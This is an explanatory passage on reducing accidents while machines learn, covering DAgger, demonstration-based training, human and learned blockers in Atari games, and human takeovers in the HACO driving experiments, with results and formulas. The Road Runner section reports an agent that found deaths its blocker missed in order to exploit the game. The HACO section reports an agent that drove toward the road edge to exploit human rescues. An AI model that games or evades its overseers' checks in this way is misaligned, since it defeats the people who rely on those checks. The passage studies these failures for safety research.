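If the trouble is that the recordings lack the learner's own mistakes, one remedy is to let the learner make them and ask the expert what to do. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell named their version of this DAgger, for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy, and record what the expert would have done in each situation it reaches.
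3. Add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the policy that does best in a check.

In the kart game, each round added one lap. After 15 rounds the policy no longer fell off the track. The earlier falls were part of the training, and they did no damage because the game put the kart back in the middle of the road.

DAgger's guarantee depends on mistakes being this easy to correct. Apart from a constant, it limits the extra cost to u × T × ε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within three steps, u is about 3, and the limit in the earlier example is 0.3 units. If a wrong action destroys the machine, u can be as large as T, and the limit returns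 to 10 units. DAgger is therefore guaranteed to solve the problem of compounding error only for mistakes that an expert could recover from.

It also exposes the machine to danger while it gathers data, because the learner is in control. In the forest experiments, the pilot moved a joystick to show the right command, and the computer recorded the command without sending it to the drone, so the drone could turn towards a tree while the pilot's joystick pointed the other way. Ross and colleagues therefore departed from the pure method by keeping the drone on a light tether and allowing the pilot to take over or force an emergency landing. The theory still holds with this change, provided that some learnable policy can stay within the region that the pilot considers safe.

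Pilots also found it hard to steer a drone that didn't respond to their commands. They tended to turn too far, and they reacted late when it did something unexpected. The researchers added a line on the screen to show where each command would have sent the drone, and let pilots give their commands after the flight, while watching video at a third of normal speed. Slow replay improves the commands but can't prevent a crash during the flight.

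After three rounds of training, the drone flew about 50 metres per failure in a park with scattered trees, where the pilot had flown more than 220 metres without hitting a tree. In dense forest, the drone flew about 40 metres, compared with about 80 for the pilot. Ross and colleagues do not report how many drones were damaged. Later variants, such as HG-DAgger, build human takeovers into the method.

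More rounds of correction do not always make a machine safer. Lee applied DAgger to the simulated drone that had failed every mission, with a supervising program that could take control when a safety check failed. After the first round, the drone succeeded in 21% of 180 test missions and crashed in 72%. After a second round, its success rate fell to 13%.

### Can demonstrations replace exploration?

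A demonstration can also teach an agent how the machine responds to commands, which the agent can use to plan for itself. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that an agent with this information never needs to explore on purpose. They were responding to algorithms such as E³, which sends the agent to the parts of the world it knows least about until it has an accurate model. For a helicopter, these include states that lead to crashes. Abbeel and Ng warned that such a policy might cause an explosion in a chemical plant.

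In their alternative, a teacher first performs the task several times. The agent uses all the data so far to fit a model of how each action changes the state, and computes the best policy according to that model. It then tries the policy on the real machine. If the policy does about as well as the teacher, the agent stops. Otherwise, it adds the data from the failed trial and fits the model again. At every stage, the agent does what currently looks best.

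In the proof, enough demonstrations make the model accurate along the teacher's usual path, so it scores the teacher's policy roughly correctly. The agent's chosen policy must score at least about as well in the model, or the agent would have copied the teacher. If that policy then does much worse in reality, the agent must have visited a situation where the model is inaccurate. That visit supplies the missing data, and this can happen only a limited number of times. With high probability, the agent ends up with a policy whose expected reward is at least the teacher's minus a chosen margin.

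The theorem assumes that the designer knows the reward function and that the agent can observe the full state. The world must have either a finite number of states or dynamics of a particular linear form. Even bad demonstrations can be enough if they visit the useful situations. The most important assumption for safety is that the agent can run trial after trial from a fresh start, which a crashed helicopter can't do until someone repairs or replaces it.

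The limits in the proof are also far too loose to reassure a helicopter's owner. For a toy problem with ten states, two actions, ten-step trials and at most one point per step, the limits for coming within one point of the teacher with 95% confidence are about 17 trillion demonstrations and 8 trillion unsuccessful policies. Real systems may need only a few demonstrations and produce only a few unsuccessful policies, but the theorem doesn't show that, and it puts no separate limit on crashes.

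Abbeel and Ng say from practical experience that policies designed to perform well "tend to be more benign" than policies designed to explore, and that none of the dozens they had flown had deliberately jerked their helicopter back and forth. Their first crash happened when a human pilot did this to explore the helicopter's limits, pushing the control sticks to their extremes, and the rotor head came apart in mid-air. The crash supports their case against deliberate exploration, but it also shows that human control does not guarantee safety during data collection.

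### Demonstrations first, corrections second

Goecks and colleagues designed their 2018 landing experiment to test whether people should switch from demonstrating to correcting. It was the first trial of the Cycle-of-Learning, a plan by Waytowich and colleagues in which a person demonstrates a task, then intervenes when the agent goes wrong, then only grades its behaviour, and finally lets it learn by reinforcement learning alone. The experiment covered the first two stages.

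Four participants each trained simulated drones for 4, 8, 12 or 20 episodes. In one condition they demonstrated every landing. In another they let an untrained policy fly and took over when necessary. In the combined condition they demonstrated the first half of the episodes and supervised the second half. The experimenters then ran each finished policy 100 times and counted a run as a success if the drone landed within half a metre of the platform's centre.

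With 20 episodes, the method that combined demonstrations and interventions landed 90.25% of the time, compared with 76.25% for demonstrations alone. With eight episodes, the combined method landed 74.75% of the time and demonstrations alone 54%. Interventions alone did worst, probably because people had to correct a policy that began with random behaviour. The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain because there were only four participants and the standard errors were as high as nine percentage points.

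The combined method also used 32% less human data on average. This figure counts only the time a person was at the controls. The method also required constant supervision, so the figure doesn't measure how much total work people were saved.

The experiment measured landing success and the amount of data, but did not count crashes. A gentle landing beside the platform and a crash into the ground were both failures. Goecks and colleagues call the training safe because a person could step in before a disaster. This is a reasonable design argument, but they did not measure how many disasters people prevented or missed, either in training or afterwards.

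### Robots that practise after pretraining

By 2025, developers were applying the same sequence on a much larger scale. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. The robotics company Physical Intelligence first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations by many robots doing many tasks. For each new job, such as making espresso or assembling boxes, the team added demonstrations of that job and then let the robot practise.

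During practice, people labelled each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. A second network learned to predict how many steps remained until success. The program used these predictions to mark each recorded action as better or worse than expected, and trained the policy on both kinds, with their marks. When the robot went back to work, the program had the policy produce the better kind of action. On the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

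Amin and colleagues describe the robot's exploration as "largely greedy", meaning that it mostly does what already seems best, apart from some randomness and the human corrections. They consider this reasonable when the imitation policy already behaves sensibly. Abbeel and Ng made much the same argument twenty years earlier, though they relied on one helicopter pilot rather than a vast library of demonstrations. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap (2026)* adapts Amin and colleagues' approach to humanoid robots in shops.

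The halved failure rate doesn't mean half as much damage. An espresso attempt fails if the robot drops the coffee filter or spills the drink, but also if it finishes too late, and most failures in the box task happened because the robot ran out of time. The study also didn't test a robot that practised without demonstrations, so it can't show what damage the pretraining prevented.

Pretraining does not remove the gaps in the recordings either. *VLA-Stem (2026)* fine-tuned a real robot arm's policy on 50 demonstrations per task. When fixed or moving obstacles were put in its way, the arm collided in 73% to 100% of trials, depending on the task and the obstacle. A separate safety policy trained in simulation cut this to 20% to 40%. Demonstrating the missing situations can itself be dangerous. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics (2025)* points out that an operator could record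 what to do when a person unexpectedly enters the robot's workspace, but the robot might not respond safely in time.

The robot in *SafeDojo (2026)* starts from a policy learned from demonstrations, then practises inside a network that predicts video of what its actions would do. *SafeDojo* trained this network on simulated runs, half of which ended in collisions, and collected only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task on the real robot. The robot can therefore learn about collisions without causing real ones during training, as long as the network predicts contact accurately enough.

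### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains the same machine with and without demonstrations and counts the damage in each case. Goecks and colleagues come closest, since they also trained a drone from scratch, but they counted landings rather than damage. *VLA-Stem* counts real collisions, but only after training, and it compares robots with and without the added safety policy.

Demonstrations would probably reduce losses for a drone that otherwise starts by moving its controls at random. The size of the saving is unknown, and it could be small for a machine that has other protection, such as Voigt and Haddadin's arms with their springy controller. A test rig like theirs, where experimenters already log every broken part, would suit an experiment to measure the saving. The experiment would also have to count the cost of the demonstrations. Potter notes that each one occupies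 a robot and a person, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

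## Blocking dangerous actions before they happen

A policy that imitates demonstrations still makes mistakes, and further trial and error can lead it to dangerous actions that no demonstrator took. A person watching the agent could block each of these actions before it happens. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this in three video games, counting accidents during learning with and without the safeguard. They also trained a program to take over the watching, since nobody can watch an agent for 100 million steps.

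### From a person to a blocker

The scheme gives the person control of the link between the agent and its surroundings:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The person looks at the current state and the proposed action, and decides whether the action would be catastrophic. If not, the action goes ahead and the agent receives its usual reward.
3. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of the reward.
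4. The computer stores the state, the proposed action and the person's decision.
5. After enough decisions, the experimenters pause the game and train a *blocker*, a classifier that imitates the person's decisions about which actions to stop.
6. If the blocker agrees with the person on a set of decisions left out of its training, it replaces the person and checks every action from then on.

The person lets through actions that are poor but not dangerous, so the agent can still learn from ordinary mistakes. The person also doesn't need to be good at the task, because checking whether an action is safe is often easier than specifying the best one, as Saunders points out in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020).

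The blocker was a neural network that scored each proposed action, given the screen image. It blocked any action that scored above a threshold, which the experimenters had to choose. A missed catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm, so Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it until the agent has enough freedom to learn.

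Choosing a safe substitute is harder to imitate than a yes-or-no decision, and the team used simple rules for it. In one game the blocker always substituted "up". In another it kept the agent's movement but cancelled its shot. In the third the agent had to choose again, and the blocker always allowed the action it rated least dangerous.

### Catastrophes in three Atari games

Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the team treated certain events as catastrophes. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen, although this is normally harmless. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on Level 1, which usually happens when the Coyote catches it.

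Two members of the team acted as supervisors. In each game, one of them watched a new agent for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down to allow time to react. The blocker then took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With a person and then a blocker overseeing them, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame (one image of the game). At the lower rate, an agent would still die about 1,000 times in ten million frames.

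The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the team used it with other agents, including one that had been trained on a version of the game that rewarded entering the forbidden zone. A few hours of one person's work can therefore protect many agents, at least when the danger is this simple.

The figure of 10,000 overstates the benefit of blocking, at least in Pong, because nothing in the game discourages an unsupervised agent from moving to the bottom of the screen. A fairer comparison is with an agent that receives the penalties but whose actions are not blocked.

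### Why penalties alone did not work

Saunders and colleagues ran that comparison too. A person first blocked the agent's catastrophic actions, as before. After that, the agent received a penalty for each catastrophe but nothing stopped it from causing one. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a whole episode, so a catastrophe could never pay. The agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one with no oversight, but in none of the games did the rate seem to be heading for zero. (Space Invaders was a weaker test. The learning software there cut every reward to +1 or −1, so a catastrophe could cost no more than a single success earned.)

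To find out why, the team counted how often a Pong agent trained with the blocker still proposed the forbidden move. They varied whether the agent chose its actions with some randomness and whether it continued to learn.

| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Some randomness in its choices | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always takes its top-rated action | 0.079 | 0 |

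With the randomness removed, the rate of attempts rose while the agent was still learning and fell only when learning stopped, which suggests that random choices had not caused the attempts. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3.

Saunders and colleagues attribute this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it trains on new data. "Catastrophic" refers to the loss of knowledge, whether or not it leads to an accident. The experiment clearly shows that continued learning plays a part, but it is weaker evidence for forgetting in particular, because other kinds of instability in the updates could produce the same pattern.

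*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) had already described how such forgetting could happen. Many agents learn from a store of recent experience. Once an agent learns to avoid an accident, it stops having new ones, and the old ones eventually drop out of the store. Nothing in the data then keeps the dangerous action's estimated value low, so the policy can drift back to it. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it disappears from the data along with the accident. Even if the store keeps everything, accidents become a tiny fraction of it.

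Lipton and colleagues' remedy was a second network, the "fear model", which estimates the probability F that a state will lead to catastrophe within a few steps. It has its own store of dangerous states that never empties, and half its training examples always come from there. The agent then learns towards the target

reward + best expected future reward − λ × F(next state),

where λ sets how strongly fear counts. On two toy problems, agents with a fear model learned to avoid catastrophe indefinitely. But an agent has to have some accidents before the fear model has anything to learn from. A human supervisor can supply examples of danger without any accidents, and a blocker that stays fixed after training cannot forget them.

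More recent methods still have this problem. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm learn a series of tasks without tipping over a coffee mug. One standard algorithm, constrained policy optimisation, is designed to keep the average number of violations below a limit. Its violations jumped when the task changed from a faucet to a button, although the rule about the mug had not changed, and jumped again when the button task was repeated. A method designed to preserve old knowledge avoided these jumps but succeeded at only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for constrained policy optimisation.

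Penalties can also make an agent too cautious to learn. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained agents on Island Navigation, a small grid where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. Early penalties led the agent to treat every square as dangerous, and it moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start. When the experimenters added prior knowledge to the agent's observations, in the form of each square's distance from the water, it explored more widely and learned to reach the goal.

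Timidity is an even bigger risk if the agent's only goal is to avoid the supervisor's interventions. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), a supervisor stopped a simulated spacecraft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An agent that learned only to avoid being stopped stayed away from the ground and never landed. The team fixed this by also penalising the agent for departing from an earlier policy that already contained some knowledge of landing. The agents in *Trial without Error* needed such a fix less because the game's score rewarded them for doing the task.

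### How the Road Runner agent got past its blocker

In Road Runner, the agent also had an incentive to die, because losing a life at the right moment lets it repeat part of Level 1, where points are easier to earn than on Level 2. Learning algorithms often discover this trick, and they are likely to find any other kind of death that the blocker fails to recognize, much as they find errors in a simulator.

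The team's first Road Runner blocker worked well initially, but after about 16 million frames, deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the agent moving along the very top of the screen to the right corner and waiting there for the Coyote to kill it. The blocker presumably let the fatal actions through because that position looks different from others in the game.

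The team then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 frames that had trained the blocker. After retraining, the average death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The first blocker had reduced it by a factor of only 2.5 compared with no oversight. Checking labels seems to be a very good use of a supervisor's time. With a real machine, though, the developers might not learn that the labels needed checking until the machine had broken something.

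A blocker can therefore pass its test and fail later, because the agent moves on to situations that neither the training data nor the test covered. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for more labelling when the agent reaches such situations. Someone or something then has to notice the new situation before the first accident.

### Disasters that one action can avert

Saunders and colleagues call the catastrophes in all three games *locally avoidable*, meaning that the agent can still escape by changing course just before they happen. For example, a Pong paddle on the edge of the forbidden zone can move up. But an agent about to lose a point often can't prevent it, because it made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier.

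Blocking suits locally avoidable catastrophes because the supervisor only has to recognize that one is imminent and know how to avoid it. The blocker can likewise assess each action from the current image. When the decisive mistake comes much earlier, the supervisor has to predict far ahead to know which harmless-looking action to stop. By the time the danger is obvious, there may be no safe action left to substitute.

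Real machines face both kinds of danger. An arm that moves slowly towards a socket can stop before it presses too hard, so a supervisor could block the final push. A fast drone needs room to brake, so the supervisor would have to block the acceleration instead. With the hypothetical advertising buyer described earlier, a supervisor could easily block the one bid that exceeds the budget, but would find it much harder to block a month of individually reasonable bids that together lose money.

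Saunders and colleagues slowed down their games to give the supervisor time to act, but nobody can slow down a falling drone. Where slowing is possible, it may make learning too slow to be practical.

### What the labels cost

The blocker needs examples of catastrophic actions, and the supervisor has to sit through many safe ones to collect them. Saunders and colleagues estimate the supervisor's time as

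C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time to judge one situation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs, and ρ is the number of situations the supervisor sees for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120:

0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The cost was this low because a new agent tries forbidden moves all the time. After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid them, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the supervisor had started with an agent that was already this careful, the cost would have been

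0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days.

Those are 24-hour days, so in eight-hour shifts it would take 333 working days to teach a blocker to keep a paddle away from the bottom of a screen. Even at 0.1 seconds per judgment, which Saunders and colleagues treat as a lower limit for people, the job would take two weeks without a break.

The formula implies that demonstrations and blocking can conflict as safeguards. Demonstrations should give an agent a more careful starting policy, but a careful agent provides fewer examples of danger, so its blocker takes longer to train. For the same reason, Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, while a person is there to block the dangerous actions.

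Penalties can also prevent the supervisor from seeing some dangers. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. After a person blocked it from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely went near the other two. The team estimated that collecting enough examples of all three barriers would take 70 hours. They solved this by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right, which is easy in a game but may be harder with a physical machine.

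Some dangers appear only late in training. In Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, the agent can fall off ledges in many different rooms, and algorithms of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach them all. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a human would have to supervise the agent for a year or more. At 0.8 seconds a frame, supervising all 100 million frames would take two and a half years of continuous work.

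Even so, a blocker is much cheaper than permanent supervision. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018), in a short conference version of *Trial without Error*, report that a person took four hours to label about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders, and estimate that supervising all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. (Taken literally, those numbers imply 500 hours. The lower figure fits if the person judged only every fourth frame, which is how often this agent chose an action.)

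### Attempts to save the supervisor's time

Prakash and colleagues tried to reduce this labour by adding a learned model of the world. Their agent first moves at random for 50 episodes and trains a network to predict what each action will do. For the next 150 episodes, a planning program generates random sequences of actions, predicts their results with the network, and takes the first action of the best sequence. An ordinary learning agent then starts with a policy learned from the successful runs and trains for another 1,000 episodes. A person blocks dangerous actions for only the first 25 episodes, or up to 1,000 steps, and a blocker then takes over. At 0.8 seconds a step, 1,000 steps would take a person about 13 minutes.

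They tested this hybrid on the four-by-four grid with a fire square and on Island Navigation, and counted how often the agent entered fire or water during training.

| | Ordinary learner | Ordinary learner with blocker | Hybrid | Hybrid with blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-by-four grid | 162 | 54 | 49 | 7 |
| Island Navigation | 188 | 157 | 100 | 22 |

The learned model and the blocker both helped, and they worked best together. On the small grid, the model alone did slightly better than the blocker alone, probably because an agent that learns faster spends less time making mistakes. But these test environments are tiny, and a model that can predict a 16-square grid may be useless for predicting how a plug will jam.

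The blocker also learned more from the same number of human decisions. With 1,000 decisions from the hybrid's early training, it agreed with the person on 89% of test examples, compared with 78% with decisions from an ordinary learner's training. The improvement came mainly from fewer false alarms. Prakash and colleagues state that the hybrid's blocker also caught a higher share of dangerous actions on average, but they report 98% for the hybrid and 98.5% for the ordinary learner.

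These better labels may not be due to the learned model. If the person watches only the first 25 episodes, the agent is still moving at random throughout the supervision. Random movement probably produced a more varied set of dangers, as a deliberate search for catastrophes would. A blocker that tested well again gave only limited protection. The hybrid's Island Navigation blocker caught every dangerous action in its test, but the agent still entered the water 22 times.

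A person can also look for danger inside a learned simulator without causing real damage. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) built such a simulator from recordings of a car-racing game. A person drove in it for about five minutes, sometimes going off the road on purpose. They then spent about 66 minutes comparing 500 pairs of short clips, saying whether each clip was safe and, if both were, which was better. The program learned a reward from these answers and used it to plan the car's driving.

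The agent had no unsafe moments in the original game during this training, while an ordinary learner spent about 50,000 steps on the grass. However, the simulator required 600 earlier recordings of the original game, and the experimenters had driven unsafely in some of them to provide examples of failure. For a real car, someone would have to create those examples under controlled conditions or use records of past accidents. The method also broke down when more than about 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

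Other researchers have automated the decision to intervene on real robot arms. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that estimates how well the task is going and starts a recovery movement when progress stalls. People were in control for 14.6% of training steps, compared with 34.3% in a system that relied on human takeovers alone. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lets the intervening program keep learning alongside the robot. On a partly different set of five tasks, the human share was 0.77%, compared with 54.03% for the same kind of human-supervised system. A person could still override the robot, so these low rates don't mean that nobody had to watch.

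These programs do a different job from the Atari blocker. Deng and colleagues argue that most human effort in such training goes into helping robots that are safe but stuck. *Q-OIL* (2026) models people's decisions to intervene as depending on how much progress the robot is making. A blocker trained on every human intervention might therefore learn to predict impatience as well as danger. The supervisors in the Atari experiments avoided this by blocking only what they had defined as catastrophic. The two robot-arm studies report success and intervention rates, but these don't establish whether the automatic interventions prevented any damage.

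## Taking over control and learning from the correction

Blocking an action teaches an agent what to avoid but not what to do instead. In a *takeover*, the person temporarily controls the machine, which prevents the failure and gives the agent a short demonstration. Suppose a car that is learning to drive drifts towards a traffic cone, and its supervisor steers it back over two seconds. If the computer records ten moments a second, it gains 20 examples of steering away from a cone that is already too close. Ordinary demonstrations contain few such examples, so takeovers help prevent compounding error.

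The computer can also record what the agent was about to do. It then has two actions for the same situation, one that the person rejected and one that the person preferred. When the person doesn't intervene, this suggests that the agent's driving was acceptable, or at least that the person didn't notice a problem.

### Two drivers in one car

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, built a method called HACO that learns from all of these signals. At each step the agent proposes an action, and a person with their hands on a steering wheel either lets it through or takes over. The car therefore follows a mixture of two policies. In any given situation, the probability that it carries out action a is

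mixed(a) = agent(a) × (1 − I(a)) + human(a) × G.

Here agent(a) and human(a) are the probabilities that the agent and the person would choose action a. I(a) is 1 if the person would reject a and 0 otherwise, and G is the total probability that the agent proposes something the person rejects. Suppose the agent goes straight on with probability 0.7, brakes with probability 0.2 and swerves with probability 0.1. If the person rejects only the swerve and always brakes instead, G is 0.1. The car then goes straight on with probability 0.7, brakes with probability 0.3 and never swerves.

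The car's safety during training depends on the person. Suppose that on any step the person lets an unsafe action through with probability at most κ and makes an unsafe move themselves with probability at most ε. The risk on that step is then at most ε + κ, however bad the agent is. Li and colleagues prove a limit on the total risk that uses the same two error rates and adds a term for how much freedom the person allows. If both error rates are 0.05%, a car that makes ten decisions a second could take an unsafe action every 100 seconds on average.

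### Three objectives and no reward

HACO's agent receives no score from its surroundings while it learns. Its policy instead tries to maximise

Q(s, a) + H − K(s, a),

where s is the current state and a is the agent's action.

Q is a *proxy value* that stands in for the missing reward. Whenever the person takes over in situation s, replacing the agent's proposed action a with an action h, the program adjusts its estimates to reduce Q(s, a) − Q(s, h). This raises the value of h and lowers the value of a. A second adjustment moves the value of each step towards 99% of the value of the next one, so actions that lead to good situations also gain value.

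H is the *entropy* of the policy, which measures how varied its choices are. It keeps the agent exploring the actions that the person permits. Without it, the agent might rarely reach the situations that the person's choices marked as valuable.

K is the total cost of takeovers that the agent can expect from now on, with later ones counting for less. The cost of a single takeover is

C = 1 − (a · h) / (‖a‖ × ‖h‖),

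where a · h multiplies the matching parts of the two actions and adds up the results, and ‖a‖ and ‖h‖ are the sizes of the actions. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. The cost is 0 if both actions point the same way and 2 if they are exact opposites. Suppose an action consists of a steering number and a throttle number. If the agent chooses (−0.6, 0.8) and the person chooses (0.6, 0.8), they agree about speed but steer in opposite directions, and the cost is 1 − (−0.36 + 0.64) = 0.72. The agent pays only on the first step of a takeover, because that is the action that prompted it.

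A flat penalty of one point per takeover would be simpler, but it can punish the agent for correcting its own mistake, because people react late and the agent may already be correcting it when they take control. When Li and colleagues tried the flat penalty, the agent learned not to move from its starting point. The cosine cost, however, does not penalize an agent for braking far too gently, because gentle braking and emergency braking point in the same direction. Only the adjustment to Q teaches the agent to brake harder.

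### The agent that drove at the edge of the road

Li and colleagues also trained an agent without any penalty for takeovers. In tests without a supervisor, it drove straight towards the edge of the road and never reached its destination.

They conclude that the agent had learned to abuse the person's help. Q reflects how well things go when the agent and the person drive together. Near the edge of the road, the person takes over and supplies actions that the agent values highly, and some of that value passes back to the actions that brought the car there. The agent therefore learns to value driving at the edge, because it leads to expert driving.

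The agent may not have had anything like a plan, since the same result could come from an agent that never learned the edge was dangerous because somebody had always rescued it. In either case, the takeovers that protected the car during training hid the danger from the agent, and the problem appeared only after the person had gone. The spacecraft failed in the opposite way, because it learned only to avoid interventions and so never landed. An agent needs a reason to avoid takeovers and a separate reason to do its task.

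The evidence for this is thin, since Li and colleagues trained only one agent without the cost. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *HAIM-DRL* with a similar method and a different driver. Their agent also drove at the boundary and succeeded in 2% of its tests. However, this was again a single run, and several other results in their tables match those of Li and colleagues digit for digit, so it is hard to treat the study as a fully independent check.

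### Thirty collisions or 2,768

The main HACO experiment used the MetaDrive driving simulator. The agent had to reach a destination on roads with other cars, traffic cones and warning triangles, and each collision counted as a training violation. Li and colleagues trained the agent on 50 road layouts and tested it without a supervisor on 50 others. One person took part in each experiment. They ran the training three times, each for 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes.

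They compared it with two earlier methods that use takeovers. In HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, the person takes over when the agent drives badly, and the agent learns to copy the corrections along with the earlier demonstrations. Intervention weighted regression (IWR), from Mandlekar and colleagues in 2020, also copies the person but gives extra weight to the moments of takeover. Neither method penalises takeovers or learns from the agent's own driving. Both started with 30,000 recorded steps of human driving, because 10,000 or 20,000 were not enough to teach basic skills. They then had four rounds of 5,000 live steps.

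The other methods in the table don't use takeovers. SAC and PPO, the algorithms from Voigt and Haddadin's study, were either penalised for each collision or trained to keep collisions below a set limit, as in constrained policy optimisation. The last three methods learned from an hour of recorded human driving, and one of them, GAIL, also trained in the simulator.

| Method | Training steps | Training violations | Violations per 1,000 steps | Test success | Violations per test episode |
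|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 83% | 0.79 |
| HG-DAgger | 20,000 live, 30,000 recorded | 38 | 1.9 | 4% | 2.38 |
| IWR | 20,000 live, 30,000 recorded | 77 | 3.9 | 64% | 3.39 |
| SAC with penalties | 1 million | 2,768 | 2.8 | 82% | 0.73 |
| SAC with a limit | 1 million | 1,840 | 1.8 | 73% | 0.72 |
| PPO with penalties | 1 million | 24,340 | 24.3 | 69% | 3.41 |
| PPO with a limit | 1 million | 11,640 | 11.6 | 51% | 1.18 |
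| Constrained policy optimisation | 1 million | 4,360 | 4.4 | 21% | 1.71 |
| GAIL | 36,000 recorded, plus practice | 3,700 | not known | 13% | 4.42 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 36,000 recorded | none | none | 11% | 6.82 |
| Plain imitation | 36,000 recorded | none | none | 1% | 1.00 |
| Human driver | | | | 98% | 0.16 |

(The rates for HG-DAgger and IWR assume that all their violations happened during the live steps.)

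The closest match to HACO is SAC with penalties, which was about as successful and safe after training. It had 92 times as many collisions during training, but it also trained for 33 times as many steps. Its rate was 2.8 collisions per 1,000 steps, compared with HACO's 1.0. Most of the gap therefore comes from HACO's shorter training, and only a factor of 2.8 comes from fewer collisions per step.

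The shorter training is a benefit because an owner has to pay for every collision, and the person's corrections are probably a large part of why HACO learned so quickly. But the total number of collisions overstates how well a supervisor prevents them at any given moment. The person drove for an average of 8,316 of the 30,000 steps, or nearly 28%. If all the collisions happened while the agent was driving, it had 1.4 per 1,000 of its own steps, half of SAC's rate.

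Even that comparison isn't quite fair, because SAC's average covers a million steps, including a long period after it had learned to drive. It would be better to compare HACO with SAC's first 30,000 steps. SAC probably collided more often then, which would make the takeovers look more effective, although an untrained agent that hardly moves may have few collisions.

Thirty collisions in 50 minutes is one every 100 seconds, even with a person watching the whole time. That rate would be intolerable in a real car. Simulated collisions cost nothing to repair, and the experiment did not include the cost of the supervisor's 50 minutes, about 14 of which they spent driving.

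HACO also worked in CARLA, a second driving simulator, where the agent saw the road from above. After 8,000 steps it succeeded in 35% of its tests, the same rate as PPO after 500,000 steps. Neither agent was close to safe, but HACO had 11.8 violations per test episode, compared with PPO's 80.8.

### Learning from emergencies

HACO's agents drove more cautiously than agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning: they tended to go slowly and often gave way at junctions. Li and colleagues attribute this to the supervisors, who usually slowed the car down to get it out of trouble. The agents saw people drive mostly in emergencies, so they learned to drive that way at other times too.

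Excessive caution can also disrupt traffic, because the cars behind have to brake as well. Huang and colleagues therefore gave HAIM-DRL a fourth objective. When their agent accelerates beyond a threshold, the program predicts how the speeds of the following cars will change and penalizes the agent for the disturbance. In one episode they plotted, HACO's car stopped abruptly three times, while HAIM-DRL's stopped once, to give way at a roundabout.

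The extra objective made little difference to safety. HAIM-DRL averaged 29.8 training violations in 30,000 steps and HACO 30.1 in the same study, with a spread of about ten either way. Test success was 85% for HAIM-DRL and 83% for HACO. HAIM-DRL's driver controlled the car for 7,759 steps, compared with 8,369 for HACO, or about a minute less at ten steps a second. Its clearest advantage was smoother traffic. Late in training, about 2% of its steps disturbed the cars behind, compared with about 4% for HACO.

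### Takeovers on real robot arms

A simulated car can collide 30 times without anyone having to repair it, but a real robot can't. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used takeovers to train physical arms on a dozen tasks, including inserting memory cards, plugging in USB cables and assembling shelves. Their system, HIL-SERL, keeps two stores of data:

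1. An operator moves the robot by remote control to collect images of success and failure. These train a classifier, which later gives the agent a reward when it completes the task and nothing otherwise.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into the demonstration store.
3. The robot begins to practise, and its own steps go into the practice store.
4. When the operator takes over, using a mouse that moves in three dimensions, the corrected steps go into both stores.
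5. The learning program draws half of each batch of training data from each store, updates the policy and sends the new version to the robot.

The human steps keep their influence even when the robot's own experience greatly outnumbers them. The memory card task took 32,000 practice steps in total. If the demonstration store held 4,000 steps, each would come up eight times as often as a step in the practice store.

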